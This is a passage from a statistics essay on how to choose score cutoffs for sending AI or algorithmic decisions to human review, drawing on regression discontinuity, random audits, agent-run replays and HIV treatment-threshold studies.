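The hospital study is closer to AI review in one respect, because a score prompts a review by people, who then decide what to do. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated an alert in four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, software scored each patient's risk of deteriorating from 0 to 100. When the score reached 65, it alerted the nurse and the physician, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist but did not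 have to give any particular treatment.

Of 9,938 patients admitted between January 2021 and November 2022, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the cutoff. Among patients at the cutoff, the alert reduced emergencies (a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). The same analysis on data from before the alerts began found no significant jump. The result is fragile, because the interval included zero with windows wider than 9 points on each side, as did the interval for a broader outcome that added deaths in hospital.

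Gallo and colleagues doubt that the estimate applies to scores far from 65. Staff may already have noticed that the highest-scoring patients are getting worse, and there are few emergencies to prevent among the lowest-scoring ones. Gallo and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the cutoff step by step and repeating the analysis each time.

### When the score keeps changing

Each patient in the hospital study had many scores, so the researchers used the highest. They recognised that an alert might change later scores, and expected the study to understate the benefit if alerts lowered them.

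Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, analyses a model with two scores per patient. Suppose a patient's first score is just above the cutoff, and the care that follows the alert keeps the second score from going much higher. Without the alert, the patient's highest score would have been far above the cutoff. Instead it is just above, which puts the patient in the same group as people who were never going to get much worse. No such patients join the group just below the cutoff, because nobody there has had an alert, so the two groups are no longer similar.

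The bias can go in either direction. In one of Hait's examples, alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others', perhaps because closer monitoring picks up more bad readings. A true reduction of 4 percentage points then looks like an increase of 1 point. The usual check for a pile-up at the cutoff misses the problem because as many patients move in as move out. Hait did not reassess the hospital study, so the example warns of a weakness in the method but does not correct the study's result.

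Agent runs have the same structure. If software scores a run at every step and engineers step in when the score reaches 0.8, their help will change the later scores, so using the run's highest score would be a mistake. Hait shows that a fuzzy analysis based on the first score recovers the right answer if early and late treatment have the same effect. That is a strong assumption for agent runs, because an early review can prevent damage that a late one can only repair.

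### Moving away from the cutoff

It is easier to tell from past records whether to raise the cutoff than whether to lower it. When a reviewer changes the system's decision on a refund, the original decision stays in the log, so the retailer can see what the system would have done without the review. If the retailer checks which changes were right, it can estimate how much review saves at every score above 0.8, and so whether it could raise the cutoff to 0.9. Doctors have no such record of how a treated patient would have fared without treatment, and engineers have no record of how an agent's run would have continued if a review had not changed it.

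For lower scores the retailer has to extrapolate. Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show that data around a cutoff reveal the slope of the effect there as well as its size. The slope is the difference between the slopes of the two fitted lines. For a new cutoff close to the old one,

*τ*(*c*<sub>new</sub>) ≈ *τ*(*c*) + (*c*<sub>new</sub> − *c*) × *τ*′(*c*),

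where *τ*′(*c*) is the slope. They apply this to a Massachusetts scholarship that waives tuition at the state's public colleges for students above a test-score cutoff. The scholarship drew students at the cutoff away from private colleges, but its effect shrank quickly as scores rose, probably because the best students had offers from much better private colleges.

In the refund example, both lines slope upward with the score. If they stay straight between 0.8 and 0.5, the loss on unreviewed claims falls by $4.00 over that range and the loss on reviewed claims by $0.92. The saving from review therefore falls by $3.08, from $1.82 at 0.8 to −$1.26 at 0.5. The average saving is $0.28 per claim, which gives the correct total of $560 a week. The lines also suggest that a cutoff of 0.5 is too low, because review increases the loss on claims scoring below about 0.62. A cutoff at that score would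 save about $1,075 a week.

Only the line for reviewed claims needs extending, because the log has unreviewed claims throughout the band. How that line is extended matters a lot. Suppose the catch rate drops from 75% at a score of 0.8 to 64% at 0.65 and 29% at 0.5, because errors with low scores are harder to see. Reviewed claims would then cost about $4.18 at every score in the band, and a cutoff of 0.5 would lose $360 a week.

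The slope is also much harder to estimate than the jump. If 300 claims a week score between 0.8 and 0.85, a year's log contains 15,600 of them. Fitting a straight line to those claims and extending it across the middle band would give an estimate of the average loss with review that is uncertain by about $1.70 either way, when the saving at stake is $0.28. Using all the claims above 0.8 would reduce this uncertainty, but only by assuming that the line is straight from 1.0 down to 0.5.

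Dong and Lewbel distinguish between how the effect differs across cases with different scores and how it would change if the cutoff moved. The two are the same only if moving the cutoff slightly leaves the effect at each score unchanged, a condition they call local policy invariance. In one of their examples of how this can fail, a higher pass mark would send more pupils to summer school and might change the quality of teaching there. A longer review queue could likewise change the quality of reviewers' work.

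*Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022) offers a more cautious way to extrapolate from a single cutoff. The analyst assumes that the true curve differs from the straight line by at most a constant times the squared distance from the cutoff, and picks the new cutoff with the best worst-case result. The allowed error at 0.5 is then 900 times the allowed error at 0.79. If the retailer allows for an error of $1.35 a claim at 0.5, lowering the cutoff that far could lose $340 a week, while lowering it to 0.65 would save at least $940 a week. These figures ignore sampling error, and the retailer has to supply the constant. Still, the method shows how a log might justify part of a change but not all of it.

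### Cutoffs that differ from place to place

An operator that uses different cutoffs for different products or countries has better evidence. Suppose the retailer owns a second brand whose cutoff has always been 0.5. That brand reviews claims scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, which cost $3.50 each on average. The brands may have different customers, so the retailer compares their reviewed claims at a score of 0.8, where both have data, and finds that the main brand's claims cost $0.22 more each. If this difference is the same at lower scores, the main brand's claims between 0.5 and 0.8 would cost $3.72 each with review. They cost $4.00 without it, so review would save $0.28 per claim.

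The difference between the brands may change with the score. Zhang and colleagues' main method limits how fast it can change as the score moves away from the range where both groups are observed. Here, the conclusion that review pays holds as long as the difference changes by less than about 19 cents for each 0.1 of score. If it changes faster, review might lose money.

Among the ways to use a log made under strict cutoffs, this one comes closest to answering the retailer's question, but only because someone else has already tried the cutoff the retailer is considering. Zhang and colleagues restrict new cutoffs to those between the lowest and highest already in use. If the second brand's cutoff were 0.6, its log would have no reviewed claims below that score either.

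The researchers tested the method on a Colombian student loan programme whose exam cutoff differed by region. For 11,635 applicants from 23 regions in 2010, the method chose new cutoffs that made 289 more applicants eligible and were estimated to raise college enrolment from 79.4% to at least 80.1%, or by about 82 students. When the researchers kept the number of eligible applicants the same and only moved places between regions, the estimated gain was at least 34 students. Nobody put the new cutoffs into practice, so these gains are only estimates. Under the method's assumptions, the new rule does at least as well as the old one on average, up to estimation error, but individual regions can do worse.

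The problem of reviewer workload remains even though the second brand has a heavier review load. If the extra work makes that brand's reviewers less careful at every score, the comparison at 0.8 counts that effect as a difference between brands and removes it. The estimate for the main brand then assumes its reviewers will be as careful as they are today.

### When people chose the cases

When clinicians choose which alerts to respond to, comparing the patients they responded to with the rest can mislead. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, published in January 2026, makes this comparison for 2,906 hospital patients whose risk score triggered an alert. Staff could decide whether to review the patient's treatment. Of the 1,409 patients they reassessed or treated within 24 hours, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with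 2.07% of the others. After adjustment for recorded differences, the risk ratio was 0.54 (0.20 to 0.88).

The comparison is weak evidence that the alerts helped, though they may well have. Staff may have passed over patients they thought they could not save, which would make the response look more effective than it was, or concentrated on the sickest, which would make it look less effective. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, could also end up in the comparison group because of the cardiac arrest. The equivalent in a review log is a claim paid by the system before an employee reviewed it.

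When employees choose which claims to review, they also determine which outcomes the retailer learns. Weighting the reviewed claims cannot correct for this if the employees chose them for reasons missing from the log. Retraining the risk score on reviewed claims alone would carry the problem into the next version, because each version would determine which labels are available to train the one after it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes using only the selected cases as a naive solution.

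Another option is to ask experts about the missing outcomes. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances. Prediction models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give quite different probabilities for the others, so good results on the first group did not guarantee good results on the second. The researchers treat the experts' answers as informed guesses, not outcomes. For the retailer, an expert's opinion on an old claim would help show whether the claim was wrong, but not whether an employee with a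 full queue would have noticed the error.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

Shen and colleagues note that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2017 to use differences between decision-makers instead. The idea is that when cases are assigned to decision-makers by chance, what happens to each case depends partly on chance.

Suppose software deals out the claims in the middle band at random between two employees, who choose which ones to send to a separate review team. The lenient employee sends 10% and the strict one 30%. Claims dealt to the lenient employee end up costing $3.05 on average, including the cost of review, and claims dealt to the strict one $2.84. The only systematic difference is that 20% more of the strict employee's claims got a review, so each of those extra reviews saved

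($3.05 − $2.84) / (0.30 − 0.10) = $1.05.

This works even though neither employee wrote down any reasons, because it compares all the claims assigned to one with all those assigned to the other. With a year of claims, the estimate would be accurate to within about 60 cents.

However, this comparison of strict and lenient employees depends on three conditions. First, claims must be assigned to employees at random, or nearly so, which rules out a queue where employees choose their own work or a specialist gets all the electronics. Second, the employee must affect the loss only by deciding whether to escalate. If the strict employee also leaves helpful notes for the review team, the $1.05 includes the value of the notes. Third, the strict employee must escalate every claim that the lenient one would have escalated. If one is suspicious of electronics and the other of clothing, this condition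 fails and the result is a mixture of effects that is hard to interpret.

Even if all this holds, the $1.05 applies only to claims that the strict employee would send and the lenient one would not. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would also bring in the 70% that neither would send. If 5% of those are wrong, reviewing them loses $1.26 a claim, and the retailer has no record of such a review. The comparison can instead help the retailer decide whether the lenient employee should be stricter, which may be more useful. In this example, compared with no review in the band, the blanket cutoff of 0.5 would save $560 a week, while having both employees use the strict standard would save $2,324, before counting the time they spend choosing.

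### When the chooser saw more than the log records

Because cases were not randomly assigned and employees saw more than the log contains, the retailer can estimate only ranges. Liu and colleagues show that a range can sometimes be enough to make a decision. They ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate than the one in use for two groups of people without being less fair. Fairness here means making each decision at similar rates in both groups. They make no assumption about why some outcomes are missing.

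In some datasets, the current algorithm would not be among the best available whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu and colleagues can then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, again whatever the missing outcomes are. Because the same outcomes are missing for both algorithms, the accuracy of each may be very uncertain while the difference between them is not. For example, if two rules treat every case with a missing outcome the same way and differ only on other cases, the missing outcomes cancel out of the comparison.

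That result concerns the accuracy of classifications, not the benefit of review, but the same reasoning shows why the retailer's problem is hard. Its two cutoffs treat only the middle band differently, and most of the review results for that band are missing, so the unknowns do not cancel out when the cutoffs are compared.

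## Records with random audits, and replays of labelled cases

The retailer's log contains no reviews of claims scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, so the retailer cannot tell from it how many of those claims the system decided wrongly. It can estimate this with a random audit, in which software picks a random share of the claims that would otherwise go unreviewed and someone checks whether the system decided each one correctly. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because chance determines which claims get checked.

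### One hundred audited claims

Suppose the retailer audits 100 of the 2,000 claims in the middle band and finds 10 errors. The estimated error rate for the band is 10%, and the usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

10% ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 10% ± 5.9%,

or roughly 4% to 16%.

The earlier examples treated the 10% as exact. If reviewers catch 75% of errors and spoil 2% of correct decisions, reviewing a claim saves $30.80 × *r* − $2.80 on average, where *r* is the error rate. Review therefore saves money when the error rate is above about 9.1%, which is well inside the interval. At 4%, lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would lose about $3,100 a week, and at 16% it would gain about $4,300. The audit can't show whether lowering the cutoff would save money, but it does rule out the much larger savings that the retailer might have expected from reading a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance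 of error.

More audits would help, but slowly. Telling a rate of 10% apart from 9.1% takes about 4,200 audits, or 42 weeks at 100 a week. At $2 each, they would cost $8,400. If the true rate is 10%, the lower cutoff gains $560 a week, so it would take 15 weeks to recover that cost. The closer the true rate is to the break-even point, the more audits the retailer needs and the less it gains by choosing the right cutoff, so at some stage it should stop auditing and pick one.

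The simple interval is valid only if the retailer decides in advance how many claims to audit. *Confidence sequences* are wider intervals that let an auditor check the result repeatedly and stop once it is precise enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses them to estimate the share of wrong labels in a dataset. Its method mixes simple random audits with audits guided by estimates of how likely each label is to be correct. It typically needed 603 to 631 audits to estimate the share to within two percentage points either way. With extreme starting guesses it did worse than simple random sampling, needing 1,566 audits when the guess was that every label was wrong and 2,352 when the guess was that every label was right.

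An audit like this measures the error rate but not the catch rate, since an auditor might spend twenty minutes on a claim that an employee in the queue would check in two. To measure both, the retailer could send the 100 claims through the ordinary queue unmarked, before any money moves, and have an auditor check them separately. But only the 10 wrong claims count towards the catch rate. If employees correct 8 of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which includes the 68% that review needs to break even at an error rate of 10%.

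### Weighting the audits

Operators have good reason to audit some cases more heavily than others, such as those just below the cutoff. They can do this without distorting the results if they record each case's chance of an audit. Suppose the retailer audits 5% of the middle band and 1% of the claims scoring below 0.5, and that reviewers find 300 errors above the cutoff:

| Score | Claims | Checked | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated errors |
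|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Below 0.5 | 7,000 | 70 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The miss rate is the share of all errors that pass without review. Here the weighted figure is 400 out of 700, or 57%. An analyst who counted the errors in the log without weighting them would get 12 out of 312, or 4%. The weighted figure is right on average but unstable, because finding one more error in the bottom band would raise it to 63%.

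Pinterest uses this kind of weighting in a working system. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, describe how the company decides which posts to send to human reviewers, who look for a particular kind of low-quality content. Cheap models settle the easy cases. A compact model that reads both images and text scores the rest, and a post goes to a reviewer if its score reaches the cutoff. Otherwise it passes, subject to a possible audit. Pinterest chooses the cutoff to meet a target for the miss rate, which it estimates as

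miss rate = Σ<sub>passed</sub> (*y*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>all</sub> (*y*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>).

Both sums cover only checked posts. *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the post is low-quality and 0 if not, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that someone would check it. For each post, the log records the score, cutoff, model version and audit probability, as well as whether the label came from an escalation or an audit. Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

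Among the posts that the cheap models did not settle, the share passing without review rose from 20.48% under the previous system to 41.99%. The estimated miss rate fell slightly, to 13.18%. Reviewers' productivity rose by 25.7%, and operating costs fell by 16.2%.

The new model first ran alongside the old one for three weeks without affecting any decisions, and then replaced it. Gao and colleagues report no randomised comparison, so a change in the posts or in the review team could explain part of the improvement in productivity and cost. Such a change is less likely to explain the doubling of the share that passed. The estimated miss rate is also calculated as if reviewers' labels were correct, so low-quality posts that a reviewer approved do not count as misses.

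Audits also matter when an operator retrains the score. In an offline test on one month of data, the researchers compared two ways of retraining a model, with the lower-scoring half of posts passing unreviewed. The miss rate was 72% after retraining on cases the model had previously got wrong, and 16% after retraining on a random selection of old cases. The logged errors were a distorted sample because most labels came from posts the model had already scored as suspicious. Over several months of data at the same setting, the average miss rate was 21.7% for a model that was never retrained, 17.7% with random selection, and 13.3% with a mixture of random, recent and uncertain cases, checked to keep it close to normal traffic.

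### Replaying finished work

An operator with a set of cases whose answers are known can test many cutoffs on them without running the AI system again. It saves the system's answers and scores, applies each cutoff in turn, and counts the errors that would have gone to a reviewer and those that would have passed without review.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 AI agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave a confidence level for its answer. Answers below a confidence cutoff would go to a clinician, so here low values lead to review.

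The researchers wanted at least 76% of final answers to be right, counting answers accepted automatically and those sent to clinicians. For each system, they used half of the cases to find the cutoff that met this target with the least review, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached 76%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The difference came from the models' stated confidence. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4. An operator comparing only accuracy would have missed that reviewers would have roughly a third more answers to check with GPT-5.4.

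Some systems produced few distinct confidence values, which left few cutoffs to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five, and the only cutoff that met the requirement on the first half of the cases was the one that sent every case to review.

### How many labelled cases a cutoff needs

The cutoff that performs best on a sample usually does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues allowed for this by requiring five percentage points more than the target when they chose each cutoff. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the cutoffs chosen this way passed the later test, compared with 46% of those chosen without the margin.

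*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) directly studies how many labels are enough. The first reviewer is JEV, a cheap AI model that judges, for example, which of two answers is better, and gives a probability for its verdict. If the probability is below a cutoff, the case goes to GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much, rather than to a person. The aim is to send as few cases as possible to GPT-6 while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with sending it everything.

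They compared two ways of choosing the cutoff from a labelled sample. The simpler one accepts any cutoff whose measured loss is at most two points. The stricter one also allows for sampling error and requires

*d̄* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02,

where *d̄* is the average difference in accuracy between the combined system and GPT-6 alone, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across cases, and *n* is the number of labelled cases. In one sample of 100, a cutoff of 0.9 lost exactly two points and passed the simpler test. Allowing for sampling error, the loss could have been 4.3 points, so the stricter test chose 0.95.

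The researchers then repeated the choice of cutoff 2,000 times on random samples from 1,850 labelled pairs. With the simpler test, the chosen cutoff lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 40% to 50% of samples, however many labels they used. With the stricter test, this happened in about 5% of samples with 96 labels. Choosing a separate cutoff for each of the two benchmarks in the data reduced that share to 0.6%. A single cutoff for mixed work can fail on the harder part. One chosen on 96 mixed pairs gained 0.8 points on the easier benchmark but lost 4.8 on the harder one.

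Li and colleagues also ran the stricter procedure live on two new sets of harder questions, with 100 labels for each. On 570 further pairs, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. The procedure escalated more pairs when the labels were inconclusive.

The retailer shouldn't conclude that 100 audits are enough. Li and colleagues had both models' answers to every labelled case, so they could see whether escalating a case would have changed the result. An audit provides the system's decision and the correct one, but the retailer would also need to know what an ordinary employee would have decided about each claim.

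### Reviewers who make mistakes

No clinician reviewed anything in the READY study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the escalated cases right, whichever cases those were. The share of correct final answers is then

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of answers accepted automatically, *a* is their accuracy, and *h* is the assumed accuracy of the clinicians. For Sonnet 5, this gives 0.704 × 83.8% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%. (This is far above 76% because of the safety margin, and because a system's stated confidence allows only certain cutoffs.)

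The researchers repeated the analysis with other values of *h*, and the comparison between the two systems changed a great deal:

| Assumed accuracy of clinicians | Review needed, Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The two systems are nearly equal if clinicians are perfect, but the gap is 27 percentage points if clinicians are weaker. The finding that Sonnet 5 needs much less review therefore depends on the clinicians' accuracy, which nobody measured.

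Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, put the reviewer's accuracy into the decision rule itself. Their classifier uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon that day. A missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3, and asking an expert costs 1. If *w* is the chance that the water is too warm and *h* is the expert's accuracy, the average cost of a review is

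1 + (1 − *h*) × (100*w* + 3(1 − *w*)).

The second part is the loss from the expert's mistakes. Review is worthwhile if the total is less than the expected loss from acting on the prediction.

When the classifier predicts a safe day, acting on that prediction costs 100*w* on average. A perfect expert is worth asking if *w* is above 1%, and the cutoff rises only to 1.4% for an expert who is right 90% of the time. When the classifier predicts a warm day, a perfect expert is worth asking if the chance of a false alarm is above one in three. The 90% expert is never worth asking about a predicted warm day, because they might dismiss one that really is too warm, at a cost of 100. With these costs, an expert would have to be more than 99% accurate before any predicted warm day was worth reviewing. A reviewer's errors can therefore change which kinds of case should be reviewed, as well as how many.

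Review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the cases sent for review. Yu and colleagues put the accuracy a reviewer must exceed at 93.05% for their classifier. In simulations, experts with 95% accuracy raised the share of correct decisions from 92.7% to 93.6%, and experts with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%.

When experts were right only 70% of the time, a rule that accounted for their accuracy reduced the average daily cost from 1.99 to 1.56. But adjusting the classifier's own threshold to reflect the costs, with no review at all, gave an average daily cost of only 0.60. An operator with weak reviewers may gain more from changing what the system does automatically than from finding the ideal cutoff for review.

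The simulated experts were equally accurate on easy and hard days, which favours the experts because escalated cases tend to be harder. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If 10% of the decisions on claims in the retailer's middle band are wrong, an employee who approves every decision without reading it is 90% accurate but catches no errors. The retailer needs to measure separately how often employees correct errors and how often they overturn correct decisions.

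It also needs those figures at the workload it is planning. Both studies hold reviewers' accuracy constant however many cases the reviewers receive. Chatrath and colleagues point out that accuracy may change with the cutoff, because a different cutoff sends reviewers a different mix of cases. Replaying old cases adds nothing to anyone's queue, and a small audit adds very little, so neither can show how employees would handle three times as many claims.

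### Reviews during a run

The replays in the READY study work because review comes after the agent has finished, so the agent has read the same record and given the same answer whatever the cutoff. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish this from review during a run, which changes what the agent does next. Suppose an engineer corrects a file after step 20 of a coding task. The saved steps from 21 onwards show what the agent did with the uncorrected file, so they can't show what it would have done after the correction. The operator has to run the agent again under each review rule or simulate the consequences. The READY study describes how to evaluate rules for review during a run but does not test any.

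An experiment with AI reviewers shows how badly a replay could mislead. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. Given one run that failed and one that succeeded, the model rated the failing run as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. The researchers then let the model intervene when it predicted failure, either by undoing the agent's last action so that the agent could try again or by adding a warning.

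On a set of question-answering tasks, intervention lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the version of the intervention. Another agent's success rate, that of GLM-4.7, fell by zero to four percentage points. The warnings and retries had derailed runs that would have succeeded. Saved runs could have shown how well the model predicted failure, but not how each agent would react to an interruption.

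Intervention did help slightly on simulated household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed without it. In a pilot with 50 tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled about 56% of those that would have succeeded. That is about 11 runs rescued and 6 spoiled in every 100. The researchers recommend running a small pilot like this before switching on any intervention.

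The pilot takes advantage of the fact that an operator, unlike a health researcher, can often start the same task twice, once with an intervention and once without. The comparison is imperfect because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance, so some of the "rescued" and "spoiled" runs would have changed anyway. The overall success rate is the safer figure to use because these chance changes cancel out in it on average.

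Reruns could also compare review times, which neither audits nor replays of finished work can do. Vasudev and colleagues did not compare early interventions with late ones, and an engineer's corrections would probably be more useful than a generic warning. Testing four review times with human reviewers on 50 tasks would take 200 reviewed runs and another 50 without review. The tasks would also have to be safe for the operator to repeat, which excludes, for example, an agent's real negotiations with a customer.

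## HIV treatment: one cutoff question, answered by records and then by trials

HIV researchers compared cutoffs using past records and later ran a trial on nearly the same question, so it is possible to check how well the records did. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and doctors track the damage with the CD4 count, the number of these cells in a microlitre of blood. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, but patients have to take them for life, and the early drugs had serious side effects. Doctors therefore often waited until the count fell below a cutoff. (A low count signals danger, so a higher cutoff means earlier treatment.)

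US guidelines changed the CD4 count cutoff for starting HIV treatment several times. In *When to start antiretroviral treatment*, Geffen and Low (2017) report that the cutoff went from 500 in 1987 to 350 in 2001 and 200 in 2003, then rose to 350 in 2007 and 500 in 2009. In 2013 the guidelines dropped the cutoff and recommended treatment at any count.

One reason for caution was Concorde, a trial that began in 1988, when AZT was the only drug available. Of 877 people who started AZT at once, 176 died or developed AIDS, compared with 171 of the 872 who waited. The virus soon became resistant to AZT, so people who started early had often lost the benefit by the time they fell ill. Combinations of three drugs later made resistance much rarer, which reopened the question of when to start treatment.

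### Copying each patient into several rules

A simple analysis would group patients by their count when they started treatment and follow them from that day. But someone who died while waiting for their count to reach 350 would never join the 350 group, so waiting would look safer than it is. Hernán (2018) describes a related problem in *How to estimate the effect of treatment duration on survival outcomes*. Only people who live a long time can receive treatment for a long time.

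Trials avoid both problems by assigning each person to a rule at the start and counting everything that happens afterwards. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, advise analysts to write down the trial they would like to have run and copy its timing, so that eligibility, assignment to a rule and the start of follow-up all fall at the same moment.

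Nobody assigned the patients in the records to a rule, and on the first day a patient's history fits many rules equally well. In *When to Start Treatment*, Cain, Robins and colleagues (2010) worked out a way to handle this using a French hospital database. They compared rules of the form "start treatment within *m* months after the CD4 count first drops below *x*", with *x* set to each multiple of 10 from 200 to 500 and *m* set to 0 or 3.

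Suppose a patient has counts of 520, 440 and 360 at three visits and starts treatment immediately after the third. With *m* = 0, the analysis goes as follows:

1. The analyst makes 31 copies of the patient's record, one for each cutoff.
2. At the second visit, cutoffs from 450 to 500 require treatment, but the patient doesn't start. The analyst stops following those six copies, which statisticians call censoring.
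3. At the third visit, the patient starts treatment although cutoffs from 200 to 360 would still require waiting. The analyst censors those 17 copies.
4. The remaining eight copies, for cutoffs from 370 to 440, continue. If the patient later develops AIDS, the illness counts under all eight rules.

If the patient had died just after the first visit, the death would have counted under all 31 rules, because the patient had not yet broken any of them. With *m* = 3, the copies for the highest cutoffs would stay in the analysis for up to three more months, which allows for the usual delay between a blood test and a prescription.

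Censoring creates a new bias. Doctors may hurry to treat patients who look ill, and the analyst then censors those patients' copies under the rules that require waiting. The copies that remain under those rules come from healthier people. To correct for this, the analyst estimates from the recorded history how likely similar copies were to remain uncensored at each visit, and gives copy *i* at visit *t* the weight

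*W*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) = Π<sub>j≤t</sub> 1 / P(copy *i* remains uncensored at visit *j* | its history up to *j*).

If half of similar copies remain at one visit and 80% of those remain at the next, a copy that remains through both counts as 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 copies. The weights are right only if exchangeability and positivity hold at every visit. The analyst must also calculate the margin of error by patient, because 31 copies of one person are not independent observations.

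For a single refund claim, this reduces to the inverse-probability estimator described earlier. Copying is more useful for agent runs, where the score changes at each step. Any run that engineers reviewed at step 50 must have lasted 50 steps, so a simple comparison of early and late reviews would leave out the runs that crashed while waiting for review.

### Two answers about deaths

Cain and a larger group of researchers then applied the method to patients in Europe and the United States, in *When to initiate combined antiretroviral therapy to reduce mortality and AIDS-defining illness* (2011). They started with more than 20,000 people with counts above 500 and analysed the 8,392 whose counts then fell to between 200 and 500. Each hazard ratio in the table is the rate of an outcome under the later start divided by the rate under the earlier one. The last two rows come from *When to start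 antiretroviral therapy*, by Lundgren, Babiker and colleagues (2013).

| Cutoffs compared | AIDS or death (95% interval) | Death alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 350 instead of 500 | 1.38 (1.23 to 1.56) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22) |
| 250 instead of 350 | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.38) | 1.07 (0.86 to 1.34) |
| 200 instead of 350 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.57) | 1.18 (0.95 to 1.46) |

People who waited to start treatment until their CD4 count fell to 350, instead of starting at 500, developed AIDS more often but, as far as the records could show, were no more likely to die. The researchers estimated that doctors would have to start treating 48 people at 500 instead of 350 to prevent one case of AIDS or one death, according to a summary in the New England Journal of Medicine's clinical digest (NEJM).

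Two years earlier, Kitahata, Gange and colleagues (2009) had reached a much starker conclusion in *Effect of Early versus Deferred Antiretroviral Therapy for HIV on Survival*, a study of 17,517 patients in the United States and Canada who had no symptoms. In one analysis, patients had starting counts between 351 and 500, and 25% started treatment within six months. Those who deferred it had 1.69 times the risk of death (1.26 to 2.26). In the other, patients had starting counts above 500, and those who deferred treatment had 1.94 times the risk (1.37 to 2.79).

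The gap between 1.01 and 1.69 is too wide to be explained by chance alone, although the teams did not compare exactly the same rules. Other records did not settle the question. A collaboration of 18 cohorts with more than 24,000 patients compared starting treatment between 251 and 350 with starting between 351 and 450. NEJM reported that the later start was associated with a 28% higher risk of AIDS or death, but no significant increase in deaths alone. By 2013, Lundgren and colleagues counted four large cohort studies on starting between 350 and 500, only two of which found extra deaths from waiting.

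### Objections to the 2009 study

The most detailed criticism came from researchers who were starting a trial on the question and so had an interest in the question staying open. In *NA ACCORD results support the importance of the START study*, Phillips, Neaton and colleagues argued that people who started early probably differed from the rest in ways the records missed. Guidelines told doctors to consider whether a patient was likely to take the drugs reliably, and in several trials, people who reliably took a placebo lived longer than those who took it less reliably.

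Kitahata and colleagues had tested how strong such a hidden difference would need to be. A factor that quadrupled both the risk of death and the odds of deferring treatment would reduce the 1.69 to about 1.30, and they considered an effect that large uncommon. Phillips and colleagues replied that several factors could combine to produce one. The records lacked data on smoking, diabetes and blood pressure, and most of the deaths with a known cause were not from AIDS. Adjusting for a history of injecting drugs, which was recorded, lowered the 1.69 to 1.28 (0.85 to 1.93), but excluding patients with that history instead gave 1.66.

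The way patients were grouped also biased the comparison towards early treatment. Suppose two patients have a first count of 520 and start treatment at the next visit. One now has a count of 510 and joins the early group, while the other has a count of 480 and joins the deferred group. They made the same choice at the same time, but the patient whose immune system was failing faster is counted as having waited. Phillips and colleagues could not say how large this bias was or whether the study's weights removed it. If the analyst copies each patient at the first visit and assigns one copy to each rule, a later count can't decide which group the patient joins.

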